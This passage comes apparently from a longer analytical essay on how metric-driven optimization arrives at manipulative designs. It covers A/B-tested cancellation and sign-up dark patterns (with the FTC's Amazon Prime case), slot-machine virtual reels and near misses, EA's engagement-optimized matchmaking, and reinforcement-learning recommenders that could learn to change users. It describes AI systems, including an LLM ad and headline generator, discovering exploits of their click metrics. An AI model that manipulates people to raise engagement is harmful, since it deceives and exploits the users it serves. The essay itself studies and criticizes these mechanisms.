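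AdLlama had no component for what customers believe or fear, but human knowledge still shaped it. The underlying model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had learned from large amounts of human writing. People and a larger language model had written its training examples under instructions such as "empathize" and "pose as a question". All the click data came from text written by human advertisers, and the researchers describe the training as a single offline round. They propose feeding the results of generated ads back into training so that the model could explore wordings absent from the historical data. The system could then discover an exploit that no advertiser had tried, which would make it more like the robot hand.

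*LOLA* (2024) combines a language model with an algorithm that learns during the test, and applies both to Upworthy's headline data. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) reports that attempts to make neutral headlines more engaging tended to produce curiosity gaps and exaggeration unless a separate control limited clickbait. Curiosity gaps and exaggeration are properties of the text, so finding them doesn't show that readers clicked more.

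Upworthy's original system only counted clicks, but a language model can also use its records to build an explicit model of readers. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), researchers give a language model pairs of Upworthy headlines with the winner marked, and ask it to describe the kind of reader whose clicks produced those winners, including what attracts and repels that reader. The descriptions then serve as simulated readers that judge new pairs.

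## Sign-up and cancellation screens shaped by A/B tests

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a flight and the "roach motel" subscription that is hard to cancel. Some are made by people who studied customers' weaknesses, but a company that keeps testing its screens can arrive at the same designs without anyone setting out to deceive.

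Misleading subscription screens can do more harm than misleading headlines, because a deceived subscriber may pay every month, while a deceived reader loses only a minute. The evidence is also better in one respect, since lawsuits over subscriptions have revealed what happened to customers afterwards and what staff knew about it, whereas Upworthy's archive records nothing after the click.

### How four successful tests can produce a dark pattern

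Suppose a film-streaming service wants fewer people to leave. Its response signal is the retention rate, here the share of people who press "Cancel membership" and are still paying a month later. At first, the button leads to a single confirmation page. Over a year, the team runs four A/B tests with 1,000 people per version, and each time it keeps the version with the higher retention rate.

The first test adds a page that lists the films a member has saved, because a marketer thinks people may have forgotten them. The second adds a half-price offer. The third changes "Continue to cancel" to "End my plan" on the button that leads from the saved films to the offer, because a copywriter prefers the shorter label. In the fourth, a designer puts two milder options, pausing and switching plans, at the top of the last page. This pushes the confirmation button for the cancellation off the bottom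 of most phone screens.

| Version | Stay because they want to | Stay by mistake | Retention rate | Mistaken share of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 60 | 10 | 7% | 14% |
| With saved films | 80 | 30 | 11% | 27% |
| With half-price offer | 130 | 50 | 18% | 28% |
| With "End my plan" | 125 | 125 | 25% | 50% |
| With reordered last page | 120 | 200 | 32% | 63% |

The people who stay by mistake think they have cancelled. With the original page, ten people close the window before confirming. After the third test, many more press "End my plan" and reasonably conclude that it has ended. The team doesn't know this, because it measures only the retention rate, which has more than quadrupled.

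The team's statistics are sound, since every winner beat its predecessor by more than chance would explain. The half-price offer persuaded 50 more people to stay willingly, which gives the team a reason to trust its metric. But the last two changes slightly reduced the number of willing members and added 150 who stayed by mistake. The harm appears later, as angry calls, refund requests and disputed card payments, none of which count against the version that caused them.

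The result is also hard to undo. If someone proposes reversing the last two changes, the test will show a loss of 140 members per 1,000, because 150 people would get the cancellation they asked for and only ten more would choose to stay. Each new version has to beat the current one, so a clear page now has to retain more members than a page whose total includes people who stayed by mistake.

### Amazon's tests of Prime sign-up pages

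The main documented example is the lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed against Amazon in June 2023. It concerned Prime, a membership for fast delivery and video that then cost $14.99 a month. Much of the detail about tests comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). The complaint contains one side's allegations, and many of the figures are blacked out in the public version.

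A shopper checking out on Amazon pressed a large orange "Continue" button. If she wasn't a Prime member, she usually then saw a page with another orange button in much the same place. In May 2018 that button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it enrolled her in Prime, typically with a free trial that turned into a paid subscription unless she cancelled. To decline, she had to find a less conspicuous link, which in some versions read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The FTC alleges that by 2018 Amazon knew some shoppers pressed the button expecting only to continue their purchase, the same misunderstanding that made "Continue" win in the invented shop.

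The team that ran Prime regularly tested new designs for these pages. Amazon judged the team by the number of subscribers, so people who signed up by mistake improved its results. A separate design team had been studying mistaken sign-ups since 2016. Amazon judged that team partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed, so these sign-ups hurt its results.

In 2018, researchers at Amazon tested a clearer page on a small share of US shoppers. The button now read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link read "No Thanks", and the price and automatic renewal appeared outside the small print. This was close to the check proposed for the invented shop, which was to rerun the test with the price printed beside the button. Sign-ups fell, which suggests that the old page had worked partly by confusing people. But the new button also no longer mentioned fast shipping, so it may have put off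 some people who would have joined knowingly. The size of the fall remains secret.

Amazon also had more direct evidence. When it surveyed people who cancelled, some gave the reason "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers didn't know they had subscribed. Those numbers are blacked out too, so they can't be used to check the testimony of several Amazon employees that only a small number of customers had enrolled unintentionally.

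According to the FTC, a September 2018 meeting focused on how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime team ended the project. In 2019 a senior vice president, Russell Grandinetti, told the team to improve the pages as much as it could "while not hurting signups". A clearer page was therefore acceptable only if it added at least as many willing members as it lost mistaken ones. When many sign-ups are mistaken, probably no honest page can meet that condition, and none did in the invented shop.

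Amazon introduced clearer pages across the US in September 2020. Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals, so the company went back to the earlier design. An internal memorandum from that year had already described why this kept happening. Amazon's experiments compared each proposal with the existing pages on sign-ups and paid members, so a clearer page counted as a loss. Another memorandum said that clarity projects would "right size" the membership to people who had meant to join, so they kept losing out to projects that increased it.

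### What Amazon's staff knew

These records make the case weaker as an example of blind search. Perhaps nobody at Amazon understood why a vague button won when it was first tested, but by 2018 staff had written down a good explanation. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal document that called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer". In a draft from late 2020, designers and researchers described the company's techniques as "designed to mislead or trick users". The FTC alleges that Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, told designers that Amazon was "okay" with the situation because people who had joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay.

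If these allegations are right, executives kept the misleading pages after being told what was wrong with them. The tests had shown which pages gained members, but the executives who chose to keep those pages understood at least part of why they worked. People had also designed the pages, just as Upworthy's writers had written its headlines.

Amazon disputed this account, and no jury ever ruled on it. Its executives testified that they worked constantly to improve the customer experience and did not believe the pages were deceptive. The company had also set up a team to deal with shoppers' frustrations, and its expert witnesses argued that the design made customers more likely to notice Prime's terms.

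The cancellation process is an even poorer example of blind search, because Amazon designed it to keep people from leaving, rather than arriving at it one test at a time as the invented streaming service did. Amazon launched the process in 2016 under the name Iliad, and according to an internal document, the goal was to get better at keeping members who tried to cancel. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. The process changed little in the US before 2023.

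Amazon's "End Membership" button only opened the cancellation process. On the next page, customers had to press another button, labelled "Cancel My Benefits" in some versions, which didn't cancel anything either. An internal working group found that some customers left before the end because they thought they had finished. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the second button's label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but US customers didn't get the new wording until October 2022.

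Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Inverse's *Are You Sure?*, which relies on Business Insider's account of leaked documents, reports that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after the launch. A figure like this includes people who changed their minds, people who gave up and people who wrongly believed they had left. The FTC offered the court evidence that helps to separate these groups. Many customers who started the process but didn't complete it used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Those who failed to cancel had, for instance, gone to another page without pressing a button to keep their membership. Some may have meant to stay and then forgotten about Prime, but most people who decide to keep a service presumably use it within three months. Amazon replied with studies in which consumers could find, understand and complete the process.

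### Testing and imitation

Testing is one explanation for why so many companies use dark patterns. A firm that tries many designs and keeps whatever improves its metrics will eventually keep some that mislead, and these are hard to remove if staff win arguments by citing test results. The other explanation is that designers copy each other. Someone who writes a decline link to make customers feel foolish doesn't need an experiment to think of it, and probably got the idea from another website.

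The Amazon case gives some support both to the idea that firms imitate one another and to the idea that firms running similar tests arrive at similar designs. In 2021 Amazon's executives asked for a comparison with competitors' sign-up and cancellation processes, and in court the company presented evidence that its cancellation process resembled those of other digital subscriptions.

The explanations are compatible, because a company can copy ten tricks and use tests to decide which five to keep. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need records of the designs that companies tried and rejected. They have such records for Upworthy's headlines, but Amazon has released nothing comparable. Amazon's case does show that tests can preserve a dark pattern, wherever it came from. Once Amazon had tested the clearer pages, anyone who wanted to adopt them had to defend a measured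 loss of subscribers, while the metric didn't count the benefit to customers who would have avoided an unwanted charge. One employee complained that colleagues congratulated each other on a new headline colour while customers weren't even told what they were signing up for.

### US law and manipulation without intent

A company can break US consumer law without meaning to deceive anyone. The FTC relied on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Under the act, a seller must clearly disclose all important terms before taking the customer's billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

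These requirements concern what the customer could see, what she agreed to and how easily she could cancel. The court applies them by asking what a reasonable consumer would have understood. The invented streaming service could therefore violate the requirement that cancellation be simple even though the marketer, the copywriter and the designer all acted in good faith.

On 17 September 2025, before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Amazon had broken the rule on disclosure because it collected billing details before showing Prime's terms. The sequence of the pages was enough to establish this. The judge left a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple, because both sides had evidence on each question that a reasonable jury could accept.

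Knowledge matters more when the FTC pursues individual executives. It has to show that the person took part in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. It also has to show that the person knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it, but not that they intended to defraud anyone. The judge held that Lindsay and another executive, Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon, because both had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. A manager who had seen only a rising retention rate, and no complaints, would have a better defence.

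The parties settled on 25 September 2025, soon after the jury trial began. The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the settlement binds Amazon for ten years.

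The settlement requires Amazon to give shoppers a clear button to decline Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Amazon can still test its screens and judge the tests by sign-ups alone, so the tests may still favour the least clear page that the settlement allows. The settlement applies only to Amazon. The FTC had issued a rule that would have made every company offer cancellation as easy as sign-up, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2025 (Transport Topics, *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*).

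### The effect test in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation by AI systems more directly. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The words "or the effect" suggest that a regulator need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. But "purposefully" seems to make intention relevant again, because it describes the techniques themselves.

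*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses this difficulty in a June 2023 draft that used almost the same words. The paper proposes inferring a system's purpose from its behaviour, without requiring the system to reason as a person does. A system would count as manipulative if it acted *as if* it were trying to change people intentionally and covertly. The paper cites the robot hand as an example of deception.

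Their proposal would probably cover an automated test that keeps showing a misleading button because earlier visitors clicked on it. But they also adopt Ashton's conditions for intent. The invented shop's program met those conditions for the click but not for the visitor's misunderstanding, so a regulator who read them strictly might conclude that the program intended to sell memberships but not to deceive anyone.

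Many dark patterns may fall outside the ban. It applies to AI systems, and a script that only counts clicks may not qualify as one, although a program that predicts each visitor's response and chooses a screen to match is more likely to. The influence must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. An unwanted subscription costs most people a modest amount, even if the total across millions of customers is enormous.

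Franklin and colleagues also object that the draft protected only people's behaviour. A system that learns what its users prefer changes those preferences through what it shows them, and the effect on their behaviour may come much later. They want the ban to cover preferences too, so that a regulator could act before people's behaviour changes.

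## Slot machines and games tuned on player data

An Amazon shopper sees a Prime sign-up page only now and then, but someone at a video slot machine can place a bet every three seconds. Gambling companies therefore have many more chances to see what keeps people playing. Since the 1980s they have also been able to change a machine's odds without changing how it looks. Video game publishers have used similar records of how people play to learn which opponents and difficulty settings make players less likely to leave.

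### How a slot machine sets its odds

A mechanical slot machine with three reels of 22 positions has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible results, so its jackpot can't be rarer than one in 10,648. Telnaes (1984) patented a way around this limit in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*. For each reel, a computer uses a random number to pick a position on a longer "virtual reel" in its memory. Each virtual position corresponds to a position on the physical reel, which stops there to display the result. Telnaes wrote that designers could use this to build a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

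Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, describes a reel with 22 physical positions and 64 virtual ones. The Double 7, a high-paying symbol, has two of each, which is 9.1% of the physical positions the player sees but only 3.1% of the virtual ones. If all three reels worked this way, three Double 7s would appear to have a 1 in 1,331 chance of coming up, but the real chance would be 1 in 32,768.

Manufacturers defended virtual reels by arguing that rarer jackpots can be larger. But some of the games Harrigan examined paid a top prize of 1,000 credits or less on a one-coin bet, which ordinary reels could easily have supported.

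Virtual reels also make it easy to produce near misses, losses that look close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the payline and a third just above it. On another of Harrigan's reels, the top symbol has one of 72 virtual positions, while the blanks directly above and below it have five each. On average, in 72 spins, the symbol stops on the payline once and just above and just below it five times each. If each blank had only one virtual position, the symbol would stop once in each place. This technique, called clustering, doesn't change the chance of winning, but it makes the symbol appear in the window much more often.

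The payback percentage is the share of the money staked that a machine returns on average. Harrigan and Dixon obtained the manufacturer's design documents for games in Ontario, Canada, for *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*. The province had approved versions of one game, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, with payback percentages from 85% to 96.2%. At a dollar a spin, $10 lasts 67 spins on average at 85% and 263 at 96.2%. The versions look the same, and players may struggle to tell them apart by playing. Harrigan and Dixon (2010) simulated 2,000 first-time players with $100 each and found that the typical player's experience did not differ significantly between an 85% version and a 98% version.

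The player can't predict which spin will pay. Psychologists call this a variable reward. People and animals often keep trying long after such rewards stop, because the failures that follow look much like earlier runs of failures. Variable rewards are the main reason people compare social media to slot machines.

### A loss that the machine celebrates

Lobstermania lets a player bet on up to 15 lines across a grid of symbols. Suppose she has $20.00 and bets one five-cent credit on each line, which costs 75 cents. Three lines win, paying two, two and five credits. The machine plays its winning sounds and animations and gives her nine credits, or 45 cents, which leaves her with $19.70.

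When a machine presents a payout smaller than the bet as a win, researchers call it a loss disguised as a win. Harrigan and Dixon checked all 259 million possible results of the version with a 92.5% payback. A player who bets on all 15 lines gets some payout on 33.5% of spins, but 60.7% of those payouts are smaller than the bet, so only 13% of spins return at least the bet. At this payback, the player loses an average of 5.6 cents on each 75-cent spin, or $67.50 over an hour of 1,200 spins.

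There is good evidence that these results mislead people. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies of the two features. Five found that players who experienced disguised losses overestimated how often they had won. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that winning sounds increased the overestimate.

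Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, instead played a negative sound after disguised losses on a simulated machine. Gamblers usually pause longer after a win than after a loss, and the negative sound made their pauses after disguised losses more like those after ordinary losses. In some conditions they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. Like the white lines in the robot hand's scene, the sound was meant to help people judge what had happened.

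It is less clear how much extra gambling disguised losses cause. Barton and colleagues report that 94% of players in one set of experiments preferred machines with many lines, but these machines also differ from single-line machines in other ways.

### The disputed effect of near misses

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the owner. He reasoned that symbols people repeatedly see with a win become rewarding in themselves. Many of the studies in Barton and colleagues' review support a weaker claim, that near misses often raise arousal and affect the desire to continue.

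The evidence on what players do after a near miss is mixed. Three of the reviewed studies linked near misses to longer sessions, but three others found no effect on how many times people gambled. The findings on the size of the next bet included an increase, a decrease and no change.

In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. They then removed all wins and near misses. People played an average of 5.9 more spins after the 15% rate, 10.3 after the 30% rate and 6.7 after the 45% rate. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* treats it as established that the 30% rate keeps people playing longest.

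*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that near misses keep people playing. In one well-known experiment, the number of extra spins varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference between groups. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments to replicate this result and an older one. Only one found that the rate of near misses affected persistence, and the most effective rate was 66%. Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, put a near miss before every win. A near miss therefore meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas near misses on real slot machines don't predict the next spin's outcome.

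Pisklak and colleagues also ran a test with students, who paid 5 cents a play for a chance to win 40 cents. After 300 plays, the program stopped paying out without warning. Some players then saw near misses in place of wins, while others saw losses in which the matching symbols came last, so the first symbol had already ruled out a win. Among the 178 people who kept playing, the type of loss made no significant difference to how long they continued. Tests with pigeons were inconclusive.

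These results don't rule out an effect of near misses either. In a further experiment, pigeons clearly learned to associate a symbol with food, but showing them the symbol did not make them persist once the food stopped, so this kind of test may be too insensitive to detect such an effect. Pisklak and colleagues also describe an analysis of casino records from 36 electronic roulette players, which found no sign that near misses led to more bets or longer play.

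### Psychology and player tracking

Slot machine companies openly discussed the effect of virtual reels on players before Nevada approved them in 1983. Harrigan quotes the hearings, which took place after a Las Vegas casino had been running 44 of the new machines for almost three months. Bally, a large manufacturer, wrote that the machines could mislead players visually, but that it would build them too if the state allowed it.

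Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, worried about machines that showed jackpot symbols next to the payline more often than the real odds justified. He called this "false advertising" and suggested that it might explain the machines' popularity. He also said IGT would want to offer the feature if regulators allowed it, because it was a competitive advantage. By 1989, a Nevada commissioner was saying that nearly every machine in the state's casinos produced near misses. Competition can evidently spread a technique even among firms that have called it deceptive.

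Regulators addressed how machines produced near misses, not how near misses affected players. The manufacturer Universal had programmed its machines to determine that a spin was a loss and then select which losing symbols to show. *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* (Harrigan, 2008) reports that a 1989 ruling found this unacceptable but allowed manufacturers to use virtual reels to create near misses above and below the payline. Queensland, Australia, later banned all intentional design of near misses.

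The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years studying the people who make and play these machines. Her book *Addiction by Design* describes teams of up to 300 people working on a game, including artists, marketers, mathematicians and engineers. In a 2013 article, Schüll reports that designers at trade conferences openly discussed how to turn casual gamblers into regular ones and keep them playing longer. One panel in 2005 was titled "Build a Better Mousetrap". Designers also turned to "dribble-feed" games, which take money slowly and steadily pay out small wins.

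Casinos also learned a great deal by watching players. Schüll's *The Touch-point Collective* describes a shift from telephone surveys and focus groups to systems that track what each player does. An executive she quotes boasted of "hundreds of touch points a week or month". According to Gizmodo's summary of her article, women under thirty and retired men, for example, have similar tastes in gambling. A casino can use this pattern to decide which games to offer without knowing why their tastes are similar.

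Pike had an idea about why phantom jackpots would tempt people, and he also had evidence that a machine was doing well. Both clearly mattered, and it's hard to separate them. A designer with only the evidence of the machine's success would have had the same commercial reason to copy it.

### Choosing opponents to keep players from quitting

Competitive online games normally match players of similar skill. In *EOMM* (Engagement Optimized Matchmaking), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed matching players in whatever way makes them least likely to stop playing. Most of the team worked at the video game publisher Electronic Arts.

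They began with records from a popular EA game, which showed that the risk of quitting depended on a player's recent results:

| Last three results, in order | Share who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Let c(i, j) be the predicted probability that player i quits after a match against player j. The method pairs everyone in the waiting pool to minimize the sum of c(i, j) + c(j, i) over all pairs.

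Suppose four players are waiting to be matched. Two are strong and have just lost twice, and two are weak and have just won twice. Matching by skill pairs the strong players with each other and the weak players with each other. If we ignore draws, one strong player ends up with three losses (a 5.1% risk) and the other with two losses and a win (2.7%). The weak players have risks of 3.7% and 4.9%, so the four risks add up to 16.4 percentage points.

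If each strong player is instead paired with a weak one and has a 90% chance of winning, the expected total for each pair is 0.9 × (2.7 + 4.9) + 0.1 × (5.1 + 3.7), or about 7.7, and the total for all four players is 15.4. The method therefore selects two lopsided matches over two fair ones. It gives the strong players an easy win when they are most likely to leave by matching them with weak players, who will probably lose.

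For the full method, the researchers fitted a response predictor to 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million players. Its inputs included the results, timing and goal differences of a player's last ten matches, how often the player had been playing and the result of the next match. The program has no variable for frustration or pride. A standard skill rating, similar to those used in chess, gave the probability of each possible result of the next match.

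Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. "Quitting" now meant not playing another match within eight hours, so quit rates were much higher than in the table. In pools of 500 players, an average of 261.2 kept playing under the new method, compared with 259.2 under skill-based matching and 259.7 under random matching. Even a method designed to drive away as many players as possible kept 258.2. In pools of 100, the new method did slightly worse than skill-based matching.

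The paper reports an average gain over skill-based matching of 0.7% per round and extrapolates this to 15% over 20 rounds, since 1.007 to the 20th power is about 1.15. But if 52% of players continue after each round, as in the simulation, only about two in a million will still be playing after 20 rounds, so a 15% gain would add less than one player per million.

A more basic problem with the test is that the simulated players quit with the probabilities given by the same predictor the program used to choose their opponents. If the predictor was wrong about people, the simulation could not reveal it. The results show that the program can optimize the predictor's output, but only a trial with real players could show that it keeps people playing.

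### Adjusting the difficulty

EA researchers Xue, Wu and colleagues also presented a method for adjusting a game's difficulty, in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017). According to *DL-DDA* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, the method aims to maximize the expected number of rounds a person plays.

To see what this objective rewards, suppose a game has one level left and a player keeps trying until she passes or gives up. Let p be her chance of passing on each attempt and q her chance of giving up after each failure. Her expected number of attempts is 1 / (p + (1 − p)q).

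| Difficulty | p | q | Expected attempts | Players who finally pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 98% |
| Medium | 20% | 5% | 4.2 | 83% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 3.6 | 36% |

The program would choose the medium level, because the easy one ends too quickly and the hard one drives people away. Many players would also enjoy the medium level most. But the program would choose it even if they found the extra attempts tedious, as long as they kept trying.

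EA has also patented systems of this kind. An application that Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues filed in 2017 describes a system that predicts how long a user will play and then, for instance, makes parts of the game easier. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarizes a related patent from 2019. A company can hold a patent without using the invention, so these documents don't show which EA games, if any, adjust their difficulty this way.

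Difficulty also affects revenue. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, call difficulty one of the most significant levers game companies have. They use field experiments to study personalized difficulty in games that are free to start but charge for extras.

### Loot boxes, heavy spenders and enjoyment

Chen and colleagues note that a publisher could replace quitting in the objective with another measure, such as spending. They also cite Runge and colleagues, who predicted which players of a casual social game were about to leave and showed how the publisher could use the predictions to make its promotions more effective. A system of this kind could learn from purchase records which offer to show each player, and when.

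One product it could promote is the loot box, a bundle of virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. Loot boxes bring the slot machine's variable reward into video games. The publisher sets the odds in software, so a buyer can't work them out from what's on the screen, just as a gambler can't count the positions on a virtual reel.

Optimizing for spending is riskier when a few people account for much of the money. Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate by Williams and Wood that about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue, or $1.8 billion a year, came from problem gamblers. The figure for lotteries, scratch tickets and sports betting was 19%. At that 60% share, a feature that makes problem gamblers spend 10% more raises slot revenue by about 6%, compared with about 4% for a feature that makes everyone else spend 10% more. A search for higher revenue would therefore favour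 features that make problem gamblers spend more, even if nothing in the system recorded who they were.

The American Gaming Association, which represents the US gambling industry, argues that addiction resides in people, not machines. Game companies can also say that people keep playing because they are having fun. Patent Arcade's summary of the EA patent describes games that are too easy or too hard as less enjoyable and therefore less played. Barton and colleagues describe a study that gives this argument some support, in which players who experienced disguised losses without near misses reported more enjoyment than players who had neither.

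Near misses are a problem for this defence, though. Six of the nine studies in the review that looked at emotional reactions found that players experienced near misses as negative, yet others found that near misses increased the desire to continue. Some gamblers told Schüll that winning a jackpot annoyed them because it interrupted their play. Players can evidently want to continue without enjoying the game, and a system that measures only time or money can't detect when this happens.

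### How blind the search was

Slot machines are a poor example of blind search, because people designed the variants and many of the designers knew something about conditioning. Skinner had published his account of near misses 30 years before Nevada approved virtual reels. Losses disguised as wins, which are payouts smaller than the bet that the machine presents as wins, are a more interesting case because they follow from letting people bet on many lines at once. A manufacturer could have arrived at them by noticing that machines with more lines earned more, although someone still had to decide that the machine should play winning sounds and lights for every payout.

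Matchmaking comes closer to blind search. The program considers all possible pairings, so no designer has to guess that a strong player on a losing streak should get an easy win. The researchers did use some psychology in choosing recent results as an input, because they expected players to react differently after several losses, but they estimated those reactions from data. If a trial with real players confirmed the simulated gains, matchmaking would be much better evidence than slot machines that a search can find such methods without a theory of why they work.

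## Recommendation feeds that maximize engagement

EA's researchers tested their matchmaking program only on simulated players. Social media companies use similar predictions on real people to decide which post or video each user sees next. Such a system can raise engagement by showing people what they already react to, or by changing them so that they react more. Studies of real feeds provide some evidence that they exploit existing reactions, but the evidence that a recommender will learn to change people comes mostly from theory and simulations.

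### Ranking posts by predicted reactions

When a user opens an app, the system collects candidate posts and predicts her reaction to each. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it.

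A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the number of points the company gives to that reaction. Suppose an app gives 1 point for a like, 12 for a reply and 8 for a share, and has two posts to rank:

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photos of a walk | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.36 |
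| An insult aimed at a political party | 6% | 5% | 3% | 0.90 |

The user sees the insult first, although she is less likely to like it than the photos. A reply earns 12 points whether she agrees, corrects a mistake or loses her temper. If every reaction earned one point, the photos would score 0.215 and the insult 0.14, so the photos would come first. The order therefore depends on the company's weights as well as on the user's behaviour. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms run A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best keep users coming back. A company that tested different weights could settle on a high value for replies without anyone deciding to promote arguments.

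Users write the posts, so the system doesn't have to invent any variants. They also adapt to it, and those who notice that insults spread may write more of them, much as Upworthy's writers learned which wordings won tests.

### Recommenders trained for later rewards

A weighted sum scores each post by the reactions to that post alone. Reinforcement learning can also credit a recommendation for what the user does afterwards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender of this kind that YouTube used in production. It chooses among millions of videos and uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn from records of which videos earlier recommenders showed, which ones people clicked and how long they watched.

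The system represents each user as a vector s, which is a list of numbers. After each step, a neural network updates s using the latest video and details such as the device and the time. Each video a also has a vector, v_a, and the system recommends the video with a probability proportional to exp(s · v_a). To calculate s · v_a, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, if s is (2, 0), a video with vector (1, 0.5) gets a value of 2 and a video with vector (0, 1) gets 0, so the system is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to recommend the first video.

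Training adjusts the vectors to favour recommendations with a high total reward:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is minutes watched. A video that someone watches for two minutes and that leads to ten minutes of the next one is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A video that the same person watches for five minutes and that leads to three minutes of the next one is worth 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7.

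Chen and colleagues say the user's vector captures her evolving interests, and they call the goal her long-term satisfaction. But the system learns about satisfaction only from signals such as clicks and watch time. It has no explicit record of what she believes or why she watches. If lonely people tend to watch long videos at night, the vectors may come to reflect that pattern without any label for loneliness.

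Chen and colleagues at YouTube could not let their system experiment freely, because testing a new recommendation means showing it to a real person. Instead, they trained it on records of past recommendations and corrected for the differences between the new system and the older ones that had made them. If the new system would show a video 4% of the time and the old ones showed it 1% of the time, each record of that video counts four times. To keep the estimates stable, they applied this correction to the current recommendation but not to the ones that follow.

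This simplification probably makes it harder for the system to learn manipulation that takes several steps. For example, a provocative video might increase engagement only when many similar ones follow it. If the old recommenders rarely showed such a sequence, the system learns to give the first video little credit. Repeated retraining could weaken this limit, because each version learns partly from its predecessors' records. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a correction that covers several recommendations in a row, which should give a better estimate of a whole sequence's value.

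### Serving an impulse and changing a person

The insult in the invented feed exploits a reaction the user already has, so a system can find that insult by optimizing engagement over only the next few minutes. Changing how she reacts usually lowers engagement at first and raises it later, so whether a system learns to do this depends partly on how far into the future its rewards extend.

Suppose a user starts in state A, where she clicks on an ordinary item 0.5 times a day on average. In state B, she clicks on one 0.8 times a day. A provocative item gets only 0.3 clicks a day, but each day she sees it in state A, she has a 10% chance of moving permanently to state B.

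An optimizer that counts only today's clicks shows her the ordinary item, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. An optimizer that counts clicks over thirty days shows her the provocative item on the first day. This loses 0.2 clicks that day but brings a 10% chance of an extra 0.3 clicks on each of the next 29 days, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.3 × 29 = 0.87 clicks. Provoking her still raises the expected total as long as at least seven days remain after the current one.

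The best strategy is therefore to provoke her until she reaches state B or only a week is left. This requires some sign of which state she is in, such as her recent clicks. But the system can gain even without one. Suppose it shows everyone provocative items for seven days and ordinary items for the remaining 23, and that provocative items earn 0.3 clicks in both states:

| Strategy | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in 30 days |
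|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 0.5 | 3.5 | 15.0 |
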